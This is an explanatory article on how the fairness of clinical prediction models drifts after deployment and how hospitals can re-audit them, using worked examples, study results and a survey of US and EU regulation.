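Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured fairness drift in 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained models on 2013 data to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs were much the same as those of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race. The researchers then applied the models to operations from 2014 to 2023 and measured performance every quarter, by race and by sex.

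The table shows the gaps in the 2013 test set, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the rate is higher for Black patients than for white patients, or for women than for men.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, by race | 5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | 2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | 3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) |
| TPR, by sex | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
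| Accuracy, by race | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| Accuracy, by sex | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | 9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | 9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) |

The intervals for women's TPR are very wide. The test set had about 34,500 operations, but only about 2,600 were on women, and fewer than 30 of those women died. The model for deaths could therefore have been much better or much worse at identifying at-risk women than at-risk men. The other two models clearly missed a larger share of cases among women than among men.

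The model was nevertheless more accurate for women on all three outcomes. Only about 2% of patients got pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model leaves the other 98% unflagged. All three outcomes were rarer among women, which tends to give them fewer false alarms and more missed cases when everyone has the same threshold, as explained earlier.

Over the next ten years, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, and the gap ended up wider. Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead, so the gap presumably closed before it opened in the other direction, and an audit at that moment would have found nothing wrong. The trend mostly reflects false alarms, so it is weak evidence of whether the model missed more pneumonia in Black patients. The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its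 gaps by race stayed about the same.

The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes, but for pneumonia the gap in calibration error narrowed. Calibration error rose for men and stayed about the same for women, whose error had been slightly larger to begin with. An auditor who tracked calibration would therefore have reported that the model was becoming fairer, even as the accuracy gap grew. The narrower calibration gap was an unintended form of levelling down, because it brought no benefit to women.

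### What updating the models did

Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever an automatic check detected that calibration had worsened across the whole patient population. Each update applied the same correction to every patient's predicted risk, without retraining the model. Over the decade, they updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

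| Gap | Without updates | Effect of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Brought it back close to its initial size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Slowed the widening |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No significant effect |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Raised accuracy in both groups but left the gap |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | None |
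| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stopped the narrowing, leaving a larger gap in later years |

The result in the last row is probably due to group size, because men had 91% of the operations. Suppose the true risk of pneumonia is 2% for both sexes, and a model predicts 4% on average for men and 2% for women. The average prediction is 3.8%, so an update that corrects the overall average multiplies every prediction by 0.52. The average for men becomes 2.1%, which is nearly right, but the average for women falls to 1.0%, about half their true risk. In this example, the update improves calibration overall but worsens it for women. In the study, updating improved calibration for women too, but less than for men.

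Updates can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The original readmission model's TPR rose over the years, while the updated model's fell below its initial level. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the original model probably overestimated the risk and flagged too many patients. Lowering the scores removed correct flags along with false alarms.

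Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%, and they judged some trends partly by eye. Each quarter, even this dataset included only about 3,700 operations on women, with fewer than 40 deaths among them. They also worked from past records, so their models' predictions could not have influenced anyone's care.

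None of these models had been debiased. The study shows that gaps in clinical models can widen or narrow within a decade, with or without updates, but not how often a gap reopens after debiasing has closed it, or whether debiased models drift more or less than ordinary ones. There is little reason to think debiased models are immune to drift, since developers fit group-specific weights or thresholds to old data, and the intensive care model described earlier became less fair in cardiac units after debiasing. But a model that relies less on demographic shortcuts might drift less.

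*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) followed debiased models over time, but with simulated drift. Of 21 combinations of model and dataset, nine never got their gap below the tolerance of 0.1. Of the other 12, five later triggered an alarm, all on the same law school data, and seven never did. The researchers set the size of each simulated drift as a share of the gap that debiasing had removed, so these results can be used to judge how the alarm behaves but not to estimate how often real gaps reopen.

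An update is also hard to judge by comparing fairness before and after it. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes this problem in Chicago-area property assessment. In the South suburbs, changes in the housing market had reduced the disparity before a new algorithm was introduced, so it had less to correct. The algorithm had also learned from recent price trends. It overvalued the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest if those trends reversed, and undervalued them if the trends continued. A hospital that retrained its model during an epidemic could have a similar problem. Running the old and new versions on the same patients, as Davis and colleagues did, at least separates the effect of the update from changes in the patients.

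### Which updates keep a fairness property

An auditor may want to know in advance which updates would leave an audit result valid. Yan and Zhang earlier required the new model to give the same predictions as the old one on the audit sample, but a large enough sample leaves almost no room to change the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, require only that the fairness gap stay the same. They measure this gap by statistical parity, the absolute difference between two groups' flag rates.

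The auditor sees which people in a sample the current model flags, but not how the model works. The owner declares a class F of models from which any replacement will come. The updates that keep the property form what Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class:

all models f in F with |gap(f) − gap(f*)| ≤ ε,

where f* is the model in F whose gap is closest to the current model's, and ε is a tolerance.

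Suppose the current model flags 20% of group A and 14% of group B, F contains a model with the same 6-point gap, and ε is 1 point. A replacement that flags 30% and 24% is in the prospect class, but one that flags 20% and 10% is excluded because its gap is 10 points. The definition doesn't use diagnoses, so a replacement in the class could find far fewer sick patients in group B. It could also flag 14% of group A and 20% of group B, because only the size of the gap counts.

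Whether an audit is possible depends on the model class F. Ajarra and Basu call a class weakly auditable if, for any required precision and confidence, a finite sample is enough for the auditor to find one model in it with the right gap and estimate that gap. They call a class strongly auditable if the auditor can identify all such models and exclude the rest.

They prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. This dimension reflects how many different gaps between groups the models in the class can produce on a small set of people. For example, a class of models that can flag any combination of two men and one woman can produce eight combinations, but only five different values for the men's flag rate minus the woman's. Flagging nobody and flagging everyone, for instance, both give zero. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of five, about 2.3. The VC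 dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, is based on all eight combinations, so it is 3.

The sample an auditor needs grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. If F has an infinite VC dimension, meaning that its models can produce every pattern of flags on arbitrarily large sets of people, no finite sample is enough for either kind of audit. An owner who wants to be free to switch to any model therefore can't get such a guarantee in advance. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so in practice the difficulty is the sample size. For 1,000 possible replacements, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a sample of about 86,000 people, though fewer may be enough.

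A guarantee about statistical parity doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, because the measure uses only the model's flags. A guarantee about the gap in true positive rates (TPR) would require a confirmed diagnosis for each case, and the paper's fairness theorems don't cover that measure. The statistical parity guarantee also assumes that the patient population stays the same, so it covers changes to the model but not changes in the population.

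### When a correct alert becomes a false positive

Some models predict events that doctors can prevent. If an alert leads to successful treatment, the event never happens, and the records show an alert for a patient who stayed well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a "victim of its own success".

Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would go into shock without extra treatment. In each group, the model flags 80 of those 100 patients and 90 of the other 900, so its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.10. After deployment, staff treat every flagged patient, but they reach group A's patients sooner.

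| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 80 |
| – shock prevented by treatment | 60 | 20 |
| Shocks in the records | 40 | 80 |
| – flagged | 20 | 60 |
| TPR from the records | 20/40 = 0.50 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| FPR from the records | 150/960 = 0.16 | 110/920 = 0.12 |

The audit counts the 60 prevented shocks in group A as false positives. It finds a TPR 25 points higher for group B, whose patients had twice as many shocks. The model is exactly as fair as before, and the real disparity is in how quickly patients get treatment. Developers who tried to close the measured gap might lower the threshold for group A, which would direct more attention to the group that already gets better care.

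The same effect can hide an unfair model. If t is the true TPR and s is the share of correct alerts after which treatment prevents the event, the TPR in the records is

t(1 − s) / (1 − ts).

Suppose t is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and treatment prevents 62.5% of the flagged shocks in group A but none in group B. The TPR calculated from the records is then 0.60 for both groups, so the audit misses the 20-point gap in t.

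Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that this instability doesn't depend on any change in the patients. They assume that the population, and how each person would respond to treatment, stay exactly the same. Only π, the probability that a given kind of patient gets treated, changes when the model comes into use:

observed risk = (1 − π) × risk without treatment + π × risk with treatment.

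If π changes, the observed risk generally changes too, as do the TPR, the FPR and the share of flags that are correct. If these change by different amounts in two groups, a model that was fair before deployment becomes unfair by the same measure afterwards. Models are deployed to influence decisions, and the more a model does so, the larger the change can be.

In one simulation, a predictor of which loan applicants will become homeowners uses only a random number unrelated to anything else, so it satisfies equalized odds at first. Lenders then become more likely to approve applicants from one group who receive a positive prediction, and the loans help these people buy homes. This makes some of the predictions come true, so the predictor's error rates fall in that group. They stay the same in the other group, so the predictor no longer satisfies equalized odds, even though it has become more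 accurate.

Flag rates don't change in this setting, because they don't depend on outcomes. In the shock example, the model still flags 17% of each group. The reverse happens when prevalence changes, because error rates then stay the same while flag rates drift. Neither measure therefore lets a hospital avoid both kinds of drift.

A prediction can also harm patients by causing the outcome it predicts. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't get ECMO and die. After retraining, the model predicts a survival rate of zero for them, and a calibration audit would find that prediction accurate.

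These effects can also spread from one model to another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive care data in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair the performance of existing models.

Treatment after an X-ray can't change whether a tumour was present when the image was taken, so diagnostic models avoid the problem of prevented outcomes. But a flag often determines who gets the scan that confirms the disease. Suppose each group has 100 sick patients, and the model flags 70 in group A and 56 in group B, all of whom are confirmed by scans. Doctors later diagnose 10 of the missed patients in group A and 8 in group B, and the rest stay in the records as healthy. The measured TPR is then 87.5% in both groups (70/80 and 56/64), although the true TPRs are 70% and 56%, a gap of 14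 points.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares decision policies before and after they affect the population. A fairer policy that looks less accurate before deployment can turn out to be at least as accurate and as fair as the alternative afterwards, if the benefits of its decisions make up for the initial loss of accuracy and don't erase its advantage in fairness.

### Measuring error rates without the effect of treatment

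Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining fairness by what would have happened without treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds require that, among patients who would have had the event if untreated, the model flags the same share of each group, and that the same holds among patients who would not have had it. In the shock example, these shares are 0.80 and 0.10 in both groups before and after deployment, regardless of how staff respond to the alerts.

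Nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, and auditing only the untreated patients doesn't solve this problem. In the example, staff treat everyone with an alert, so the only untreated patients who go into shock are the ones the model missed. The model's TPR among untreated patients is therefore zero in both groups.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, find that monitoring untreated patients can still detect changes in calibration, which compares patients with the same score. This works if, at a given score, treatment is unrelated to the outcome a patient would have had without it, or if any bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. For a fairness audit, one of these conditions would have to hold within each group. The second may fail if clinicians gradually trust the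 model more, as researchers expect with a sepsis alert system that the paper describes.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, estimate the counterfactual error rates. As in the correction for missing patients, they reweight the data, giving each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − π), where π is the patient's estimated probability of treatment. If staff in the shock example treated a random half of the flagged patients, 40 of the 80 correctly flagged patients in each group would go untreated. With a weight of 2, those 40 would count as 80, and the estimated TPR would be the correct 80/100. The method requires auditors to have recorded everything that affects both treatment and outcome. It also requires some patients of every kind to go untreated, so it can't work if staff treat every flagged patient.

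The researchers audited a COVID-19 risk model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to help decide which patients to transfer to dedicated hospitals. They divided 3,519 patients into six groups by two age bands and three racial categories, and counted the transfer as the treatment. Both the average and the largest difference between groups failed their test at a tolerance of 0.1. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients. Some groups were so small that the estimates were very uncertain, and for younger Black patients the researchers could not calculate an interval for the share of cases missed.

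A trial can avoid assumptions about who gets treated. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning hospitals, units or teams to work with or without the model. If the model also runs where staff don't see its alerts, auditors can compare its predictions with outcomes it did not influence. Such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the patients, the treatments or the model may change again.

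## How to repeat a fairness audit during clinical use

Hospitals can't run a new trial whenever a model may have drifted, so most will have to re-audit it using their ordinary records. Each audit will have the same problems with samples, labels and treatment. Repeating the audit also makes a false alarm more likely, because a noisy gap measured often enough will eventually look large by chance.

### The audit plan

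For the chest X-ray model, a hospital could agree on a plan like this before any doctor sees a flag:

1. Run the model silently on the hospital's own patients.
2. Choose the main measure and a tolerance, here a TPR gap of 5 percentage points between groups A and B.
3. Record each patient's group in the same way throughout, with "unknown" as a category.
4. Allow every patient the same follow-up time for a diagnosis, here 12 months.
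5. Measure the gap each time a set number of confirmed cases has accumulated.
6. Apply an alarm rule chosen in advance.
7. Investigate every alarm, then recalibrate, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. One named person is responsible for this.

In a silent test, the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results, which avoids the feedback effects described earlier. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUC or similar measures, but far fewer compared the model's outputs with diagnoses made in the clinic. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes wide variation in how these tests are run and a lack of clear guidance.

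The right measure depends on the clinical use. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* prioritizes the share of cases missed, compared at a fixed alarm rate, because nurses who get too many alarms may start to ignore them. For predictions of death in hospital, it prioritizes calibration and recommends also reporting the worst calibration error in any range of scores. In its simulations, that error was about five times the average.

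A hospital can also set a minimum performance for each group. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends blocking the model's use for any group for which its performance falls below the minimum. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported results by group as it recommends, and none had set a minimum in advance.

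Follow-up time matters because diagnoses arrive late, and they may arrive later for one group than for another. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that outcome labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Suppose each group has 100 sick patients, and the model flags 85 in group A and 75 in group B. Scans confirm all the flagged cases within weeks. After three months, 10 of the missed patients in each group have returned with symptoms and been diagnosed. The measured TPRs are 85/95 = 89% and 75/85 = 88%, so the gap seems to be 1 point. Once the remaining 5 patients in group A and 15 in group B are diagnosed, the TPRs are 85% and 75%, a gap of 10 points.

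With a 12-month wait, the audit always describes the model's performance a year ago. In the meantime, auditors can check for shifts in the images or the scores without waiting for diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues propose testing for such changes first and testing performance if one appears. But checking the scores alone can miss a change in who the patients are. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) varied the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Checks on the model's outputs detected fewer than 5% of these shifts. Comparing features of the images themselves generally worked much better.

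Hospitals also know about some changes in advance. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends that a team watch for upcoming software updates, new coding standards and new clinical guidelines, and work out which models each will affect. A new scanner or model version is a good reason for an extra audit.

### Why repeated significance tests cause false alarms

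An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor runs it once on a perfectly fair model. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm over a series of audits of such a model.

| Number of audits | Retesting all patients so far | Testing only new patients each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

The middle column comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which addresses the same problem in trials that researchers check before completion. The risk grows more slowly there because successive tests share most of their data. *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* gives the formula for the last column, 1 − 0.95^k for k independent tests. A hospital that audits every quarter reaches 20 audits in five years. Repeated testing also makes false passes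 more likely, so a hospital that repeats an equivalence test until the model passes has more than a 5% chance of certifying an unfair model.

One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last, for example by starting at a 2.5% significance level and halving it at each audit. The total risk of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but by the tenth audit the level is about 0.005%, so only a very large gap would trigger an alarm.

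Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. It works like a series of bets against the model's fairness. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money, and each round uses one sick patient from each group. The money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (flag for A's patient − flag for B's patient),

where a flag counts as 1, no flag counts as 0, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.4, the auditor gains 40% if the model flags only A's patient, loses 40% if it flags only B's, and otherwise breaks even. If the true TPRs are equal, the expected gain is zero whatever the stake. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20, so the auditor can raise an alarm at that point with a lifetime false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

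If the TPRs are 85% and 70%, a stake of 0.4 makes the money grow by about 3.3% per round and typically reach 20 after about 93 pairs of sick patients. If they are 85% and 80%, reaching 20 takes about 690 pairs even with the best stake. Auditors don't need to know the gap in advance, because the method adjusts the stake after each round using the results so far. Another version subtracts a tolerance from the difference in every round and uses separate bets for the two directions. This version takes much longer when the true gap is only slightly above the tolerance.

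Chugg and colleagues compared their betting-based test with ordinary tests on benchmark credit, census and health insurance data, not on live systems. Ordinary tests repeated without correction produced far more false alarms than intended, and corrected ones usually took longer than the betting-based test to detect an unfair model. As with a single significance test, the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that a model is fair.

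### The cumulative sum rule

Hospitals may prefer a rule that tracks recent changes. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gap(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Here gap(t) is group A's TPR minus group B's at reading t, k is the gap the rule ignores, and h is the alarm threshold. A second sum with the signs reversed covers a gap in the other direction. With k = 0.05 and h = 0.10, a series of readings might look like this:

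| Reading | Gap | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 (alarm) |

Once the gap rises to 0.09, each reading adds 0.04, and the third triggers the alarm. A steady gap of 0.07 would trigger it after six readings, and a single reading above 0.15 would trigger it at once.

The sum can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay a later alarm. Without that limit, ten readings of 0.01 would bring the sum to −0.40, and a gap of 0.09 would then take 13 readings instead of three to trigger an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a rule for choosing k that amounts to taking the midpoint between the usual gap and the gap one wants to detect. If those are 0.01 and 0.09, k is 0.05.

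Real readings are noisy, so even a fair model will eventually cause an alarm. A rule can be judged by its false-alarm interval, which is the average number of readings between alarms when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, which is the average number of readings between a real change and the alarm. The table gives approximate values of both for k = 0.05, assuming that the TPR is 85% in both groups until group B's falls by 9 points.

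| Confirmed cases per reading (A and B) | h | False-alarm interval | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 25 | 0.10 | 26 readings | 3 readings |
| 250 and 25 | 0.20 | 180 readings | 5 readings |
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.10 | several thousand readings | 3 readings |

Suppose group B has 25 confirmed cases a month. With monthly readings and h = 0.10, the hospital would have a false alarm about every two years. Taking a reading every four months, after 100 cases, would avoid nearly all false alarms, but the hospital would take about a year to detect the real change. Keeping monthly readings and raising h to 0.20 is better, because false alarms would occur about every 15 years and the hospital would detect the change in five months. The follow-up time for diagnoses adds to these delays.

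Auditors should keep the sign of the gap. With 25 cases from group B, chance alone produces an average gap of about 6 points in either direction. If a rule with k = 0.05 ignored the sign, its running total would keep rising towards an alarm even if the model were perfectly fair. *KAISEN* subtracts the average gap measured during a quiet baseline period, which also deals with this problem.

### Tests of repeated audits

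Three studies from 2026 tested methods for repeated or sequential audits, but none of them followed a model in real use.

*KAISEN* used only synthetic patients, with 16 disease tasks and three simulated cohorts for each. In every window of 1,200 patients, it measured the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. From window 20, it gradually lowered the scores of true positives in the Medicaid and uninsured group. The alarm threshold was a multiple of the gap's standard deviation (σ) during eight baseline windows, with a fixed minimum.

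| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | False-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

At 6σ, the model scored about 3,000 patients between the start of the shift and the alarm. The mean delay excludes shifts the monitor never detected, so it makes strict thresholds look better than they are.

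Results also varied widely between the simulated cohorts, which the averages don't show. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one set of cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The second set had a noisier baseline, so the rule set a higher threshold for it, which made the shift harder to detect. So a hospital can't assume that a threshold tuned elsewhere will work for its own patients.

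*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the study with simulated drift described earlier, used public data from seven sources. Its only health data came from a survey rather than clinical records. For each debiased model, the simulation gradually reversed 60% of the change that debiasing had made to the gap in flag rates. The study monitored this gap with a CUSUM rule equivalent to k = 0.11 and h = 0.10.

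Debiasing had left nine models with gaps above 0.1, and their alarms came within two steps of deployment. An audit that only compared results before and after debiasing would have counted some of these models as improved. The five later alarms came seven or eight steps into the drift. One model's gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 without an alarm, because the excess was too small and too brief to add up to 0.10. A hospital that considers a gap of 0.13 harmful would need a smaller k or h.

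Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied an outside auditor who can query a model but not inspect it. They used fixed test pools of census income data, so the data didn't drift. The auditor queries the model about one person at a time, up to 4,000 people, and compares how well the results fit two hypotheses, that the gap between women and men is above 5 points and that it is 5 points or less. The audit declares a violation once the first hypothesis fits about 16 times better than the second, and compliance once the second fits about 4.7 times better than the first. Passing a model therefore takes less evidence than failing it, and the researchers don't claim that these thresholds guarantee particular error rates.

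The audit needed about 200 queries on average for a 17-point gap in flag rates. For gaps of about 9 points, it needed about 2,400, and 25% to 30% of audits ended without a verdict. Audits of gaps in true positive rate (TPR) were inconclusive more often, 80% of the time for a true gap of 7.5 points and 70% for 8.2 points. A fixed-sample test that used all 3,362 positive cases gave the right answer every time, but this is weak evidence for the test because the same cases defined the right answer. Access to the model's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, cut the queries for the 9-point gaps to about 700 but didn't consistently help with TPR gaps.

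Evidence from real use is scarcer. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that the governance of deployed clinical AI has been discussed widely in theory but rarely implemented. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that continuously recalculates each model's performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol. If a gap exceeds its limit, the platform returns the model to silent mode for revalidation, and rolls it back if the problem persists.

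### After an alarm

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks are inconsistent about what counts as drift and what should trigger action. Hospitals therefore have to define both themselves, preferably before the first alarm.

Auditors can first look for causes outside the model. Staff may have begun recording race differently, one group's follow-up may be incomplete, or better treatment may be preventing the outcomes the model predicts. Next, auditors can check whether the patients or the images have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence of disease from the model's outputs, resample the old data to match it, and compare the images again. If the difference disappears, a change in prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, possibly along with the prevalence. A correction designed for a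 change in prevalence can make the model much worse if the cause is a new scanner.

Automatic diagnoses of the cause of a gap between groups need caution. *KAISEN* includes one that tests whether the gap comes from features that act as proxies for group membership or from wrong labels. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when it received the correct list of proxies. When it received unrelated features instead, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases, and its output did not indicate that the list was wrong. In 36 of those cases, it reported no material disparity.

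The remedy depends on the cause and the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal. Recalibration is appropriate if one group's scores have become too high or too low, but it may not close a gap in error rates. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, recalibrating each group separately improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the error-rate gap in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48, from 51 points to 22 on average. If the problem affects only bedside X-rays, the hospital can stop using the model for those. If the model misses many serious cases in one group and nobody can find out why, withdrawing it is safer, as long as care without it is no worse for that group.

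Acting on noise can do harm too. Davis and colleagues warn that statistically significant changes may trigger updates that have no clinical value. In the study with simulated drift, debiasing widened the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points. Very small groups can also produce very large gaps. One test set included one Native American and seven Asian defendants, and one model's equalized odds gap was 100 points. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap was about 30 points. Auditors should still report such groups, but with the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect. With 25 confirmed cases in group B, a single reading can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more.

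After changing the model or its thresholds, auditors should start a new series of readings, because the old ones describe a different model.

### Reviewing patients the model did not flag

If doctors and the model keep overlooking the same patients in group B, every audit will show equal TPRs, and the cumulative sum will stay near zero for years. Repeating the audit only makes the wrong result look more reliable, because every audit relies on the same kind of diagnosis.

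Expert review of a random sample can break this pattern if it includes patients whom the model did not flag. Suppose a hospital X-rays 4,000 patients from group B in a year. The model flags 600, and follow-up confirms disease in 180 of them. Experts then review a random tenth of the 3,400 unflagged patients and find six sick people among these 340. Each stands for ten patients, so the model probably missed about 60, and its estimated TPR is

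180 / (180 + 60) = 75%.

With only six cases found, the 95% interval for the TPR runs from about 58% to 89%. If each review takes five minutes, the 340 reviews take 28 hours. Reviewing half of the unflagged patients would narrow the interval to about 71% to 80%, but would take about 140 hours. The hospital would also need a similar review for group A, and a second reader would double the reviewing time.

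As with relabelling, experts can use their time better by sampling unevenly. Here, they would review a larger share of the unflagged patients with high scores and weight the results. Every patient must still have some chance of selection. If the hospital reviews one in four patients with high scores and one in 20 with low scores, each missed case counts as four in the first group and as 20 in the second. Chugg and colleagues' betting tests can use such samples if the selection probabilities are known, even when these change over time or differ between groups, although very uneven weights slow the tests down. They tried this on insurance records sampled by region, not on medical reviews.

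The hospital can spread the reviews over the year and combine the results. Experts should not see the model's output or the original diagnosis, since either could influence their judgement. They will still miss disease that isn't visible on the X-ray.

### Small hospitals and missing race data

A hospital with 25 confirmed cases a year from group B would take almost four years to collect the 93 pairs required for the betting test to detect a 15-point gap, and about 28 years to collect enough for a 5-point gap. Davis and colleagues call for practical recommendations that suit both small community hospitals and large academic centres.

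Ten such hospitals could collect 93 pairs in less than five months. They would only need to share each confirmed case's group and whether the model flagged it, not the images. But simply pooling the cases can create a TPR gap between groups that exists at none of the hospitals. Suppose the model's TPR is 90% for both groups at one hospital and 70% for both at another. If the first hospital treats 80% of group A's sick patients and 20% of group B's, and the second treats the rest, the pooled TPRs are 86% for group A and 74% for group B. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the groups' TPRs within each hospital and then averaging the gaps.

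Pooling results across hospitals can also hide a problem at one of them. If one of ten equal-sized hospitals has a 15-point gap and the others have none, the average gap is 1.5 points. Each hospital should keep its own record and investigate each missed case, even if it has too few for a useful statistical test.

*KAISEN* notes that group data are often missing or poorly coded in real health records. Auditors who leave out patients whose race is unknown assume that the model performs equally well on them. Suppose the model flags 85 of 100 sick patients recorded as belonging to group B, and 42 of another 60 sick patients whose race is unknown. An audit that ignored the 60 would report a TPR of 85% for group B. The actual TPR could be as low as 72% (85/118), if only the 18 missed patients among the 60 belong to group B, or as high as 89% (127/142), if only the 42 flagged patients do.

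Missing data can also look like drift. If the hospital starts asking every patient about race, some of those 60 will move into group B, and the measured gap may change even though the model and the patients are the same. Auditors should report the share of patients whose race is unknown each time they measure the gap. If that share changes, they can ask a random sample of the unrecorded patients for their race before concluding that the model has become less fair.

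## What regulators and hospitals require after approval

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law expressly requires anyone to repeat a fairness audit at fixed intervals after a medical model goes on sale. Some rules require developers or hospitals to monitor a model, but they don't specify which groups to compare, how large a gap is acceptable or how often to check.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is a test before use enough? | Are repeated subgroup audits required? |
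|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, applied by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Binding | Usually, for permission to sell | Not in general |
| FDA guidance on AI devices over their lifetime | Draft, not binding | No, it encourages monitoring | No |
| FDA guidance on pre-agreed model changes | Final, not binding | Not for the changes, which need their own tests | Only if the agreed plan includes them |
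| US non-discrimination rule on decision tools (Section 1557) | Binding on hospitals with federal funding | No, the duty is ongoing | Not expressly |
| US transparency rule for tools in health records | Repealed from 28 December | It required disclosure, not tests | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | No | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, duties for medical devices | Adopted, but the duties start on 2 August 2028 | No | Not expressly |

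### What the FDA asks of developers

Software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device in the United States, so the chest X-ray model would need the FDA's permission before it could be sold. Most developers get it by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nobody compared the older product's errors across groups, equivalence to it is weak evidence of fairness.

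After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports are poorly suited to finding a fairness gap, because a report of one missed tumour doesn't show whether the model misses 15% or 30% of cases in that patient's group. Calculating that rate requires a count of all the cases. The FDA can attach monitoring conditions to an individual device, but it has no general rule requiring developers to recalculate error rates by group.

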